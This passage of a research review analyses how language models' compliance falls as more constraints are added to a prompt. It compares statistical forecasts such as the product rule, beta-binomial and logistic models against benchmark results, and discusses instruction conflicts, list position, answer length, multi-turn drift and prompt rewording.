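| Product of rates from prompts with the same number of instructions | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Beta-binomial | 5 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Logistic regression on the number of instructions | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Logistic regression on the number and identity of instructions | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

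For ten writing instructions, the product rule's prediction was off by 34 points when it used success rates from single-instruction prompts, but by only 2 points when it used rates from ten-instruction prompts. The second version is not much use as a forecast, because anyone who has run the ten-instruction prompts can count the perfect responses directly. It is useful for testing whether success on one instruction is independent of success on the others, which was nearly true for these six models.

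The beta-binomial model allows successes to cluster in some responses. It gives each response its own pass probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1), and applies that probability to every instruction in the response. But it uses the same curve for one instruction as for six, so it cannot represent a per-instruction pass rate that falls as instructions accumulate. That is probably why its prediction was off by 19 points at six style rules.

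Logistic regression makes no assumption about single instructions. It fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, directly to the all-pass rates at different counts *n*:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ succeed}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bn)}}$$

This worked about as well as the accurate product, and about 500 sample responses were enough to fit it for the writing tasks. It extrapolates less well. When Harada and colleagues fitted it to prompts with up to nine instructions, its prediction of the ten-instruction rate was off by 3 points. The error grew to 9 points when they fitted it to prompts with up to seven instructions, and to 15 points with up to five.

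The benchmark's detailed results allow the same comparison for individual models. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced all of them, but the pattern is clear. Each forecast below is an average pass rate raised to the tenth power, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Pass rate alone | Pass rate among ten | Forecast from rate alone | Forecast from rate among ten | Measured all-pass rate |
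|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100 | 98 | 100 | 82 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96 | 92 | 66 | 43 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 54 | 20 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 87 | 66 | 25 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 74 | 39 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 75 | 60 | 6 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B both follow a single instruction 95% of the time, so a test with one instruction per prompt cannot distinguish them. With ten instructions, Claude follows all of them on 48% of prompts and Qwen on 2%. Claude's pass rate per instruction falls only from 95% to 93%, but the product rule raises that rate to the tenth power, which lowers complete success from 60% to 48%.

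The product rule can mislead when it is applied to an average rate instead of each constraint's own rate. On StyleMBPP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 80% of the individual rules when a prompt contained all six. Raising 80% to the sixth power predicts that 26% of programs will meet all six rules, but only 1% did. The cause was a single rule, the limit of 79 characters per line, which Claude met 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five. Multiplying the six separate rates, including that 2%, predicts the result correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20% on the same rule. Another rule requires a copyright licence at the top of the file, and a model that writes the licence as long unbroken lines would break the limit every time. Harada and colleagues did not test that explanation, but a sharp drop on one rule looks more like a conflict between two requirements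 than a general effect of having six.

### Fifteen models, up to twelve constraints

Vasileva covered newer models and longer lists of constraints. The benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint, including rules about letters, sentence lengths, tables, arithmetic and logic puzzles. Software draws between one and twelve of them at random, sets their details (which letter to avoid, how many words to write), shuffles their order and attaches them to a writing topic. It discards any combination that no text could satisfy. The ranges for these details are the same however many constraints are drawn, and the constraints' average individual difficulty did not vary significantly with their number. Longer prompts are therefore harder because of the number of constraints rather than the difficulty of each one.

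Vasileva fitted a curve to the average pass rate for one to eight constraints:

$$\text{per-constraint pass rate at } k \text{ constraints} = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

The curve then predicted the pass rates for nine to twelve constraints, which were not used in the fit, with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. But the curve describes an average over fifteen dissimilar models, so its close fit doesn't show that each model follows a simple law. For each added constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 28% of its pass rate and Claude Opus 4.7 only 2%. Ten of the fifteen models did better at twelve constraints than their own fitted curves predicted, mainly because some constraints, such as avoiding a particular word, stay easy no matter how many others are added.

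Vasileva also reports a threshold for each model: the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of the responses meet them all. These thresholds provide another test of the product rule. The next table includes two forecasts. The first is calculated by raising the single-constraint pass rate to successive powers until the result falls below one half. The second uses the same method, but with the pass rate the model achieved at each number of constraints.

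| Model | Forecast from rate alone | Forecast from rate at each count | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 and six others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 meets a single constraint 98.4% of the time. If that rate held as constraints were added, it could handle 42 before most of its responses missed at least one. But its rate per constraint falls to 84% by seven constraints, and at that point most responses already miss at least one. When the product rule uses the rate measured at each count, it predicts this threshold exactly for twelve of the fifteen models. The other three did better than predicted, so their misses must be concentrated in fewer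 responses than if they were independent.

Some of these thresholds reflect the test's settings as much as the models. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), including any reasoning before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth of the fifteen models with that limit, and second after Vasileva raised its limit to 16,384. A larger limit also moved DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five. Refusals accounted for about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts. A response that stops early or refuses the task tends to miss most of its constraints at once, which looks like a failure to follow instructions but needs a different fix.

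The programs that check the constraints also made mistakes. In a pilot version, a model could avoid the letter "j" throughout an essay and then fail because it added a note saying that it had avoided "j". Vasileva then scored only the text between answer tags. A later audit found that one program had misread the format of correct logic-puzzle solutions 1,051 times, and Vasileva corrected those scores. At least one fault remains. In a sample of responses marked as failures on a task that asks for items in order, about 27% were correct but in a format that the program could not read.

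### Which constraints fail first

A constraint's pass rate when given by itself is a poor predictor of its pass rate when combined with others. The table gives pass rates from Vasileva's data, averaged over the fifteen models.

| Constraint | Alone | Across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Include a bullet list of a given length | 99% | 67% |
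| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |

Every model could write an exact number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but across all prompts they managed it just over half the time. Compliance with structural constraints, such as counts of words, sentences and paragraphs, fell by 7.3% of its single-constraint rate for each added constraint, compared with 3.6% for lexical constraints, which concern the letters and words that appear. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, report a similar order for a different set of instructions, with compliance falling least for rules about word choice and most for rules about format and length.

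Vasileva argues that the underlying difference is between constraints that a model can settle with one decision and constraints that it must track throughout the text. As evidence, Vasileva compares strict scores with scores that give partial credit. Responses earned 79% partial credit for using no word twice, but only 28% complied fully. For reproducing a described scene as structured data, the two scores were almost equal, because models either did it or did not. As more constraints were added, pass rates tended to fall faster for those with a larger gap between the two scores (rank correlation 0.58).

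The product rule offers a simpler explanation for the same pattern. A constraint on every sentence is really a separate requirement for each sentence. If a model gets each of ten sentences right 95% of the time, the whole text complies 60% of the time. If added constraints lower the rate per sentence to 93%, the whole text complies only 48% of the time. The same drop lowers compliance by only two points when a constraint depends on a single decision. Vasileva's data do not separate this effect from a limit on how much a model can track at once, and both may operate.

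The ban on a letter does not fit either account well. It applies to every word, and models followed it only 47% of the time when it was the only constraint, but its pass rate barely changed as the number of constraints grew. Most violations came in the first fifth of the response, so the models tended to break the rule early or not at all.

### How independent are the failures?

Vasileva describes failures within a response as nearly independent because the average correlation between pairs of constraints was only 0.067. But at eight constraints, applying the product rule to the pooled pass rate of 40.7% gives a forecast of 0.08%, about a seventieth of the measured 5.7%.

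The beta-binomial model shows how much of the difference the correlation can explain. A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β. The average pass rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation between any two constraints in the same response is 1/(α + β + 1). An average of 0.407 and a correlation of 0.067 therefore require α = 5.67 and β = 8.26. The chance of meeting all *n* constraints is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ succeed}) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

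The first factor is 0.407, the second 0.447, the third 0.481 and the eighth 0.605. They rise because each success is evidence that the response is one of the better ones, which makes the next success more likely. The product of all eight factors is 0.48%. A correlation of 0.067 raises the forecast sixfold, but the result is still well below 5.7%.

Pooling the models explains more. At eight constraints, the pass rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the fifteen results gives 1.5%. GPT-5.5 accounts for most of that average, because 0.802 to the eighth power is 17% and no other model's result exceeds 4%.

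| Forecast for eight constraints | Responses that meet all eight |
|---|---|
| Pooled pass rate, independent failures | 0.08% |
| Pooled pass rate, correlation of 0.067 | 0.5% |
| Each model's own pass rate, independent failures | 1.5% |
| Each model's own pass rate, correlation of 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Measured | 5.7% |

The correlation and the differences between models together account for about half of the measured rate. The correlation between pairs of constraints doesn't determine how often all eight are met together, and this could explain the rest. For example, two different patterns of failure would both leave the average pass rate at 40.7% and the correlation at 0.067. In the first, 4.4% of responses meet all eight constraints and the others meet each constraint independently 38% of the time. In the second, 8.9% of responses fail every constraint and the others meet each one independently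 44.7% of the time, so only 0.1% of responses meet all eight.

Whole-response failures may also be more common in some models than the average correlation suggests, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair of constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program scored the entire output, including the reasoning, and many constraints failed together. When given eight constraints, Gemini met 30% of them on average, so almost no responses would be perfect if constraints failed independently. But if its successes came mostly in responses that met all eight, its all-pass rate could be close to 30%, which alone would raise the average over fifteen models by as much as two percentage points.

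Vasileva also directly compared all-pass rates with an independence forecast and found that models beat the forecast at every count up to eleven constraints. This comparison is hard to use because models beat the forecast by 26 points even with a single constraint, when there are no other failures to correlate with. The forecast seems to have used each constraint's average pass rate over all counts, which is too low for prompts with few constraints.

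Failures cluster much more when every constraint depends on the same ability. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva also tested ten models that can process images, asking them to pick out objects in a generated scene that met up to eight conditions. The correlation between failures was 0.89, and a single factor, how accurately the model perceived the scene, explained 88% of the pattern. At that correlation and a pass rate of 50% per condition, the beta-binomial model predicts that 43% of responses will meet all eight conditions, compared with 0.4% if failures were independent.

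The same applies on a smaller scale to text, where the correlation reached about 0.5 for constraints that share a feature. Success also depends on the prompt. When models tried the same prompt five times, they mostly repeated the same failure. Failures can therefore be almost independent across the constraints in a response and still strongly dependent across attempts.

### When instructions conflict

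Anand and Chattaraj kept the combinations that Vasileva and Harada's group removed, arguing that nobody screens real prompts for conflicts. They wrote 24 instructions, 22 of which a program could check, and drew random sets of up to 20. At each set size, three models answered ten requests for advice under each of 30 sets. The table gives the per-constraint pass rates.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
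|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 60.4% | 43.3% | 20.0% |

The three models perform almost identically up to five instructions and then diverge. For Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, the best-fitting curve starts nearly flat and then bends downwards, whereas Vasileva's pooled data show a constant proportional loss. The ranking also depends on the task. On coding problems with 20 instructions, Sonnet met 45% of the instructions, GPT-5-mini 44% and Gemini 34%.

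Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 are impossible to satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Nine of the 15 involve a rule that the whole answer must be valid JSON, a strict data format that does not allow headings or bullet points. In one example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and obeyed the JSON rule, which made it fail four others, including those requiring a heading and a closing summary line.

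The list of impossible pairs shows how much of the decline would occur even with a perfect model. A random set of five instructions contains 0.65 impossible pairs on average. Because several pairs often share one instruction, dropping about 0.43 instructions per set removes them all. This lowers a perfect model's score by eight or nine percentage points, more than half of the fall from 96% to about 83%. In a set of 20, a perfect model would have to drop two to four instructions and would score between 80% and 90%, while the three models scored between 20% and 60%. Logical conflicts therefore explain much of the early decline but only a minor part of the decline at 20. They also make the all-pass rate at 20 zero by design, so this experiment cannot test the product rule on long lists.

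Other pairs are possible to satisfy together, but models rarely do so. Anand and Chattaraj compared how often Sonnet met both instructions in a pair with the product of its two single-instruction rates:

| Pair | Rates alone | Predicted together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullet points; a section listing assumptions | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Exactly three numbered citations; at least two named sources | 90%, 85% | 77% | 5% |
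| At most 50 words; a heading before the reasoning | 100%, 100% | 100% | 40% |

An assumptions section usually has bullet points of its own, which would take the total past five. A writer could number the assumptions instead, but the model did not do this. About 12% of the 216 satisfiable pairs did significantly worse than their separate rates predict. That figure is rough, since it lies just outside its reported interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. A larger number did better than predicted, often because one instruction made another easier to meet. For example, a required section gives the model a natural place to name its sources.

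Anand and Chattaraj conclude that conflicts between instructions cause the collapse, while Vasileva finds that interference plays little part and failures simply accumulate. Much of the disagreement comes from how they chose their combinations of constraints. Vasileva's software rejected about 32% of random combinations at four constraints and 98% at twelve, which removed the conflicts most likely to appear.

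The two studies also measure different things. Let a pair of constraints have pass rates *a* and *b* alone and *a′* and *b′* together, and let *C* again be the covariance of their successes, so that the chance of meeting both is *a′b′* + *C*. Anand and Chattaraj measure the difference between this and the product of the rates alone:

$$(a'b' + C) - ab = (a'b' - ab) + C$$

Vasileva's correlation depends only on *C*, so it can miss one constraint's effect on another's pass rate. Suppose a model always meets a JSON rule and a title rule when each is given alone, but always writes JSON and never the title when given both. Adding the JSON rule lowers the title rule's pass rate from 100% to zero, yet *C* is zero because neither result varies when both rules are present. A low correlation therefore shows that failures don't cluster, but constraints may still change each other's pass rates. Comparing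 a constraint's pass rate in prompts that contain another particular constraint with its rate in prompts of the same length that don't would show whether they do.

Anand and Chattaraj's own results suggest that conflict is not the full explanation. GPT-5-mini's performance fell the most, but it had the fewest significant conflicts (36, against 41 for Sonnet and 48 for Gemini), and Anand and Chattaraj attribute its decline to accumulation. Their claim that all models share the same conflicts also has only weak support, since the correlations between models' patterns of interaction are between 0.23 and 0.28.

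*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that the number of instructions matters even when none of them conflict. Kutomanov argues that adding ordinary constraints also makes the text harder to write, so a study that uses them cannot separate the two effects. The experiment therefore used meaningless text and rules that each replaced one word with another, so that no rule could conflict with another or make it harder to apply. GPT-4o mini still made more errors as rules accumulated. It could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. These results are for one small model from 2024 and may not hold for others.

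### Coding rules and newer models

Most of these constraints are artificial, such as requiring an essay's sentences to grow steadily longer. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 30 rules from real programming style guides, such as a limit on the number of branches in a function. The researchers added up to five compatible rules to each of about 2,200 coding problems and tested 31 models. They attribute the decline in complete success to the pass rates for individual rules multiplying together. To check this against their figures, the forecasts below raise each model's single-rule pass rate to the fifth power.

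| Model | Everyday tasks: forecast | Everyday tasks: measured | Contest problems: forecast | Contest problems: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 55% | 47% | 30% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Kimi K2 | 44% | 30% | 10% | 12% |

For all seven leading models that Zhong and colleagues highlight, the forecast is 3 to 14 points too high on everyday programming tasks and 2 to 6 points too low on contest problems. Falling pass rates would explain the overestimate on everyday tasks. Contest problems may vary more in difficulty, which would concentrate failures in the hardest problems and leave more of the others with perfect scores. The data are consistent with this, but Zhong and colleagues do not report which rules failed together.

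With five rules in the prompt, the share of programs that passed their functional tests also fell, by about 6% on average, although no rule concerned what the program should do. But in StyleMBPP, that share stayed roughly stable as rules were added. An all-pass rate that covers only the listed constraints can therefore overstate how often a user gets a usable result.

Tests published in autumn 2026 cover somewhat newer models, though not the ones released that season. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put one to three program-checked constraints into conversations of four to ten turns and scored the final reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, met every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks. The individual constraints were hard, and the models met only 37.5% of them on average.

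The losses in this benchmark do not follow the product rule. With three constraints, most models kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate, whether that rate was 41% or 16%. The product rule predicts a proportionally much steeper fall for the weaker model, from 16% to 0.4% instead of about 5%. The model at 41% would fall to 7% instead of about 14%.

Selection may explain part of this result. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could satisfy all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. For a three-constraint task, the model had to satisfy all three in the same attempt, so the three-constraint tasks that remain probably contain easier constraints than the single-constraint tasks. The filter guarantees every task is possible, but it makes comparisons between different numbers of constraints less reliable.

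All these studies count constraints over a whole response. *LIFT* (2026) instead assigns constraints to particular sections of a document and varies the number per section. When that number stayed the same, constraints in other sections had only a mild effect on frontier models such as GPT-5.5, while smaller models continued to get worse. This suggests that for strong models, the pass rate for each constraint depends largely on how many constraints apply to the same piece of text. Spreading constraints across sections would then help preserve that rate, but the chance of meeting every constraint would still fall as the total grows. If a document has ten sections with three constraints each, and a model meets each constraint 98% of the time independently of the others, only about 55% of its documents will be free of errors.

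## What changes the error rate on a single instruction

How often a model meets a constraint depends on the number of constraints in the prompt, the kind of constraint, the length of the answer and any other work in the same prompt. The number of constraints is sometimes not the most important of these. Human reliability analysts would treat each condition as a candidate performance-shaping factor, measuring how much it raises the error rate and then testing whether its effect multiplies with the effects of the others.

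### From 500 keywords to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested far longer lists of instructions than earlier studies had. In its benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, such as "accountability". Each word is one instruction, and a program searches the report for it. The researchers took the words from American companies' annual filings and kept the 500 that a small model was least likely to produce. They ran 20 models five times at each list length.

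When asked to include 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Accuracy fell in three patterns as the list grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined roughly linearly. Weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped steeply from the start and levelled off at 7% to 15%. On long lists, most errors were missing words, and few were wrong forms of a word.

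Part of the decline may come from how short the reports are. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to come from the list. A report that short has little room for them all, even if the model has kept track of them.

*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a May 2026 rerun of the original test by Arize, a company that sells evaluation software. Arize first retested three of the old models. Their scores came within 3 points of the published ones on short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000.

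| Model | Result on longer lists |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Starts to omit words at about 750; omits nearly half at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Includes about half at 5,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Does very well up to 5,000; beyond that, often uses up its whole output on reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | Includes 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 |

The exact figures are uncertain. Arize called GPT-5.5 only 92 times and DeepSeek 56 times, including trial runs. Opus refused many prompts because of combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", so Arize removed alarming words from the list and retried. But the improvement at 500 words, from 68% at best to 100%, is too large to be noise. At 5,000 words, a score of 99% still means each report is missing about 50 words. If the misses are independent, practically no report will be complete.

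### Why seven constraints can be harder than 500 keywords

In Vasileva's tests, most of GPT-5.5's responses missed at least one constraint once a prompt contained seven. This is a stricter measure than Arize's, which is the share of keywords a response included, but GPT-5.5 also did worse in Vasileva's tests when errors are counted per constraint. It missed about 16% of Vasileva's constraints at seven per prompt, compared with about 1% of Arize's keywords at 5,000 per prompt.

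A required word can go in any sentence, has to appear only once and seldom interferes with another required word. The model can also lengthen the report to fit more required words. But a rule that fixes the number of sentences applies to the whole text, and the model can break it by adding a sentence to satisfy a different rule.

Vasileva also gave models prompts that no text could satisfy, to see which constraints they would drop. When a prompt banned a letter but required words that contain it, the models included the words 82% to 89% of the time, even with two to six further constraints. Required words are therefore among the instructions models follow most reliably, although models missed even these more often when the prompt included other constraints. A claim that a model can follow 2,000 instructions means little unless we know the kind of instruction and what else is in the prompt.

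### A unit of load

Each of Kutomanov's rules replaces one target word with another. Kutomanov chose this kind of rule because all such rules are alike, so their number can serve as a unit of measurement. The words come from a fixed vocabulary of 2,220 one-syllable nouns, each encoded as a single token by the tokenizers Kutomanov used.

Every occurrence of a target word is a Bernoulli trial, an attempt that either succeeds or fails. For example, a request with two rules and a 20-word text in which each target appears five times produces ten trials. A program compares each position in the answer with the correct text. GPT-4o mini received 2,958 requests with up to 256 rules and texts of up to 10,240 words, which produced 642,430 trials.

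Kutomanov then fitted a formula for the chance $\pi$ that a replacement is correct:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = G(v,s) + P(p) + M(m) + R(r) + b$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The variables are the length of the text *v*, the word's position in the answer *s*, the share of the text's distinct words that have a rule *p*, the number of rules *m* and the rule's place in the list *r*. The term *b* stands for the difficulty of the particular request. Converted into odds of an error, the fitted curves give these effects:

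| Condition | Change | Odds of an error multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | Doubles | 1.5 |
| Rule's place in the list | From 1st to between 65th and 128th | 3 |
| Text length, early in the answer | Doubles, beyond about 270 words | 5 |
| Word's position, late in the answer | Doubles | 14 |
| Share of words to replace | From almost none to one in 16 | 3 |
| Share of words to replace | From almost none to all | 11,000 |

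The share of words to replace can matter far more than the number of rules. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right in a text made up of eight different words. It got nearly all of them right in a text with 64 different words, although that text was longer, and only one word in eight needed replacing. This agrees with the *LIFT* result that strong models respond mainly to how many constraints apply to the same piece of text.

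Error rates also differed widely among requests with the same load. A difference of one standard deviation in *b* changes the odds of an error about elevenfold, so errors are concentrated in the difficult requests.

Under the lightest possible load, the log-odds of a correct replacement could fall by 13.84 before accuracy dropped to 95%. Kutomanov defines the model's instruction capacity, 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct, as the number of rules at which the penalties for the list's size and for every rule's place in it add up to that amount. Because this total includes every rule's penalty, the capacity is not the list length at which one replacement in 20 goes wrong. At 37 rules, the list's size accounts for about 2.2 of the total and the places of all the rules for about 11.

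That total does not apply to any single replacement. The 37th rule loses 2.2 because of the size of the list and only about 0.55 because of its position. Under these light conditions, its error rate on the fitted curves is far below 5%. The capacity may still be useful as an index for comparing models, but a prompt writer cannot use it to determine how many rules are safe.

### Place in the list and length of the answer

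In Kutomanov's data, models follow the first eight rules in a list almost equally often, and compliance then falls faster and faster. Given the effect measured for positions 65 to 128, a model that follows a rule 99% of the time at the top of a list would follow it 97% of the time in those positions, and a 95% success rate would drop to 87%.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured the effect of position by dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. The ratio is near 1 on short lists, peaks at 150 to 200 words and returns to between 1 and 1.5 for most models beyond 300. They conclude that when models are overloaded, errors no longer concentrate in later instructions but spread evenly across the list.

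The ratio could also return towards 1 while the effect of position stays constant, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose that placing an instruction late always triples the odds of an error. If the error rate for early instructions is 5%, the rate for late ones is 13.6%, a ratio of 2.7. If the early rate is 60%, the late rate is 82%, a ratio of only 1.4.

Putting important rules first is a reasonable default, but it doesn't suit every model. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, described in Kutomanov's review, GPT-4 more often included words from early in a list, while LLaMA3-8b more often included words from late in the list.

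The length of the answer had a much stronger effect on GPT-4o mini. Under a minimal load of rules, its accuracy stayed at 95% or more for about the first 3,300 words of an answer, according to the fitted curve. In about a third of all requests, the model also skipped lines, merged them or stopped early. Doubling the length of the text multiplied the odds of these errors by about eleven. For a given text length and share of words to replace, the number of rules did not affect those odds. Kutomanov counts a missing word as a wrong replacement, so the steep loss of accuracy late in an answer probably reflects both these errors and rules the model stopped following. Shortening the list of rules would do little to prevent skipped, merged or missing lines, but splitting the text into shorter pieces should help.

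### A demanding task alongside the instruction

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) started with 90 prompts that each contain a writing task and a rule that a program can check. It then added unrelated work, such as arithmetic problems or a news article to summarise. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the rule.

| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
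|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| A news article to summarise | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

With five arithmetic problems, the error rate rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.7 in all three models. This is between SPAR-H's factors of 2 for moderate complexity and 5 for high complexity. The estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for o4-mini's pass rate is 54% to 80%. Two of the models also did better with three problems than with one, which would not be expected if more problems simply overloaded them.

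The drop in compliance depended on the rule. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with a rule to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points, but compliance with bans on certain words barely fell. Mittal compares this with prospective memory, people's ability to remember to do something later. In this account, the model has to follow a ban at every word but produce a closing phrase only long after the instruction.

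Ambiguity is another possible explanation. In the prompt, the instruction to end the essay with the phrase comes before "Additionally, please also complete the following" and an arithmetic problem. A model could end the essay correctly, then solve the problem and fail the check. Each type of rule also had only six prompts.

Mittal's experiments give weak support to the idea that repeating an instruction near the point of use reduces errors. When Mittal added or removed only a reminder at the end of the prompt, the average gain was between 1.7 and 5.8 points, and compliance fell in some conditions. Mittal also reports a separate experiment in which the reminder restored compliance to between 90% and 100%, but that version of the prompt also put the rule under a prominent heading and dropped the original writing task. With one arithmetic problem, responses to it averaged 317 tokens instead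 of 624, so the models had less to do. Kutomanov's review describes stronger evidence from conversations about images, where repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points.

Rules can also make the other task harder. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower with a formatting rule. Mittal also highlights a fall from 93% to 27% in o4-mini's arithmetic, which cannot be attributed to the rule alone because the 93% is for one problem without a rule and the 27% is for three problems with a rule.

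### Fifty turns of conversation

Canaverde and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in conversations of 50 turns. When the user stated one constraint at the start, the models' average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Gemini, the best of them, lost about 11% or 12%. In shorter conversations of four to ten turns, Xu and colleagues found no decline, no matter how early the user stated the constraint.

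When the user replaced the constraint every ten turns, accuracy returned to its initial level with each new constraint, even at turn 41. Conversation length therefore cannot be the whole cause of the decline. Accuracy seems to depend on how many turns have passed since the user stated the constraint, although it also fell faster after each replacement than at the start.

Kutomanov points out that SEQUOR's judge wrongly rejects 11.5% of compliant answers, which is about the size of the smallest measured declines, and that this error rate might grow during a conversation. The full recovery in accuracy at turn 41 is evidence against such growth. Constraints stated only once raise a different problem. Canaverde and colleagues removed the oldest turns when a conversation exceeded a model's context length, so some models may no longer have had the constraint in context. In the version that mixed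 additions and replacements, however, every active constraint was at most 15 turns old, and average accuracy still fell by 27%.

Models were less accurate when constraints came one at a time. Accuracy fell by 63% on average when the user added a second and a third constraint during the conversation, compared with 38% when all three came at the start. Part of the larger drop is expected, because those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. But models also did worse after the user added the third constraint than in conversations that had all three from the start.

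### Rewording the request

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a widely used set of instructions that a program can check were followed. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a constraint that does not count towards the score, and three change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words where the original asks for at least 400. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but passed both the original and all nine variants for only 78.4%.

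This kind of fall would occur even if the variants were no harder than the originals, because there are ten chances to fail. With a 95.9% chance of passing each version independently, a model would pass all ten 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures cluster in particular prompts. The clustering is much stronger in Qwen3-0.6B, which passed 58% of the originals and would be expected to pass all ten versions of only 0.4% of prompts if its failures were independent, but passed all ten for 22%.

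The type of variant mattered too. The next table shows how often GPT-5 passed an original prompt and all three variants of one type. If each of the four prompts had an independent 95.9% chance of passing, all four would pass 84.6% of the time.

| Variants | All four passed |
|---|---|
| Rewording | 90.4% |
| Changed detail | 88.7% |
| Extra constraint | 86.5% |

Rewording therefore reduces reliability the least, and part of the headline drop comes from adding constraints. When prompts that GPT-5 had passed were reworded once, it failed about 2.7% of them. Rewording can also turn failures into passes, so the average error rate doesn't necessarily rise by 2.7 points. Wording is better treated as a source of variation than as a factor that makes instructions harder. Even changing a word limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many of Qwen3-8B's passes into failures when Dong and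 colleagues varied the limit in steps of ten.

Models also vary when they answer the same wording twice, so an experiment needs to separate this variation from the effect of rewording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) did this with factual questions and arithmetic. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two different wordings led to different outcomes more often than two samples of the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on one test, the figures were 17.2% and 6.6%. A team that tests each system prompt by repeating one phrasing of a user's question many times will therefore miss much of the variation that users will encounter.

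### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers disagree about whether this helps them follow instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that compliance fell as the reasoning grew longer, in models including Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B. The suggested cause is the added text between the constraint and the final answer. In November 2026, however, Xu and colleagues found that more reasoning consistently improved compliance. They tested newer models, so their result is probably the better guide to current ones.

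Reasoning can also make a model slow. In Jaroslawicz and colleagues' test, o4-mini took 12 seconds to write a report with 10 required words and 436 seconds with 250. Reasoning can also use up the tokens needed for the answer, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the longest keyword lists.

### Do the factors multiply?

HEART multiplies error probabilities. SPAR-H does the same unless three or more factors are adverse, in which case it multiplies the odds of error. The two rules give nearly the same results when errors are rare. Testing them requires varying two conditions in the same experiment, which only a few of these studies do.

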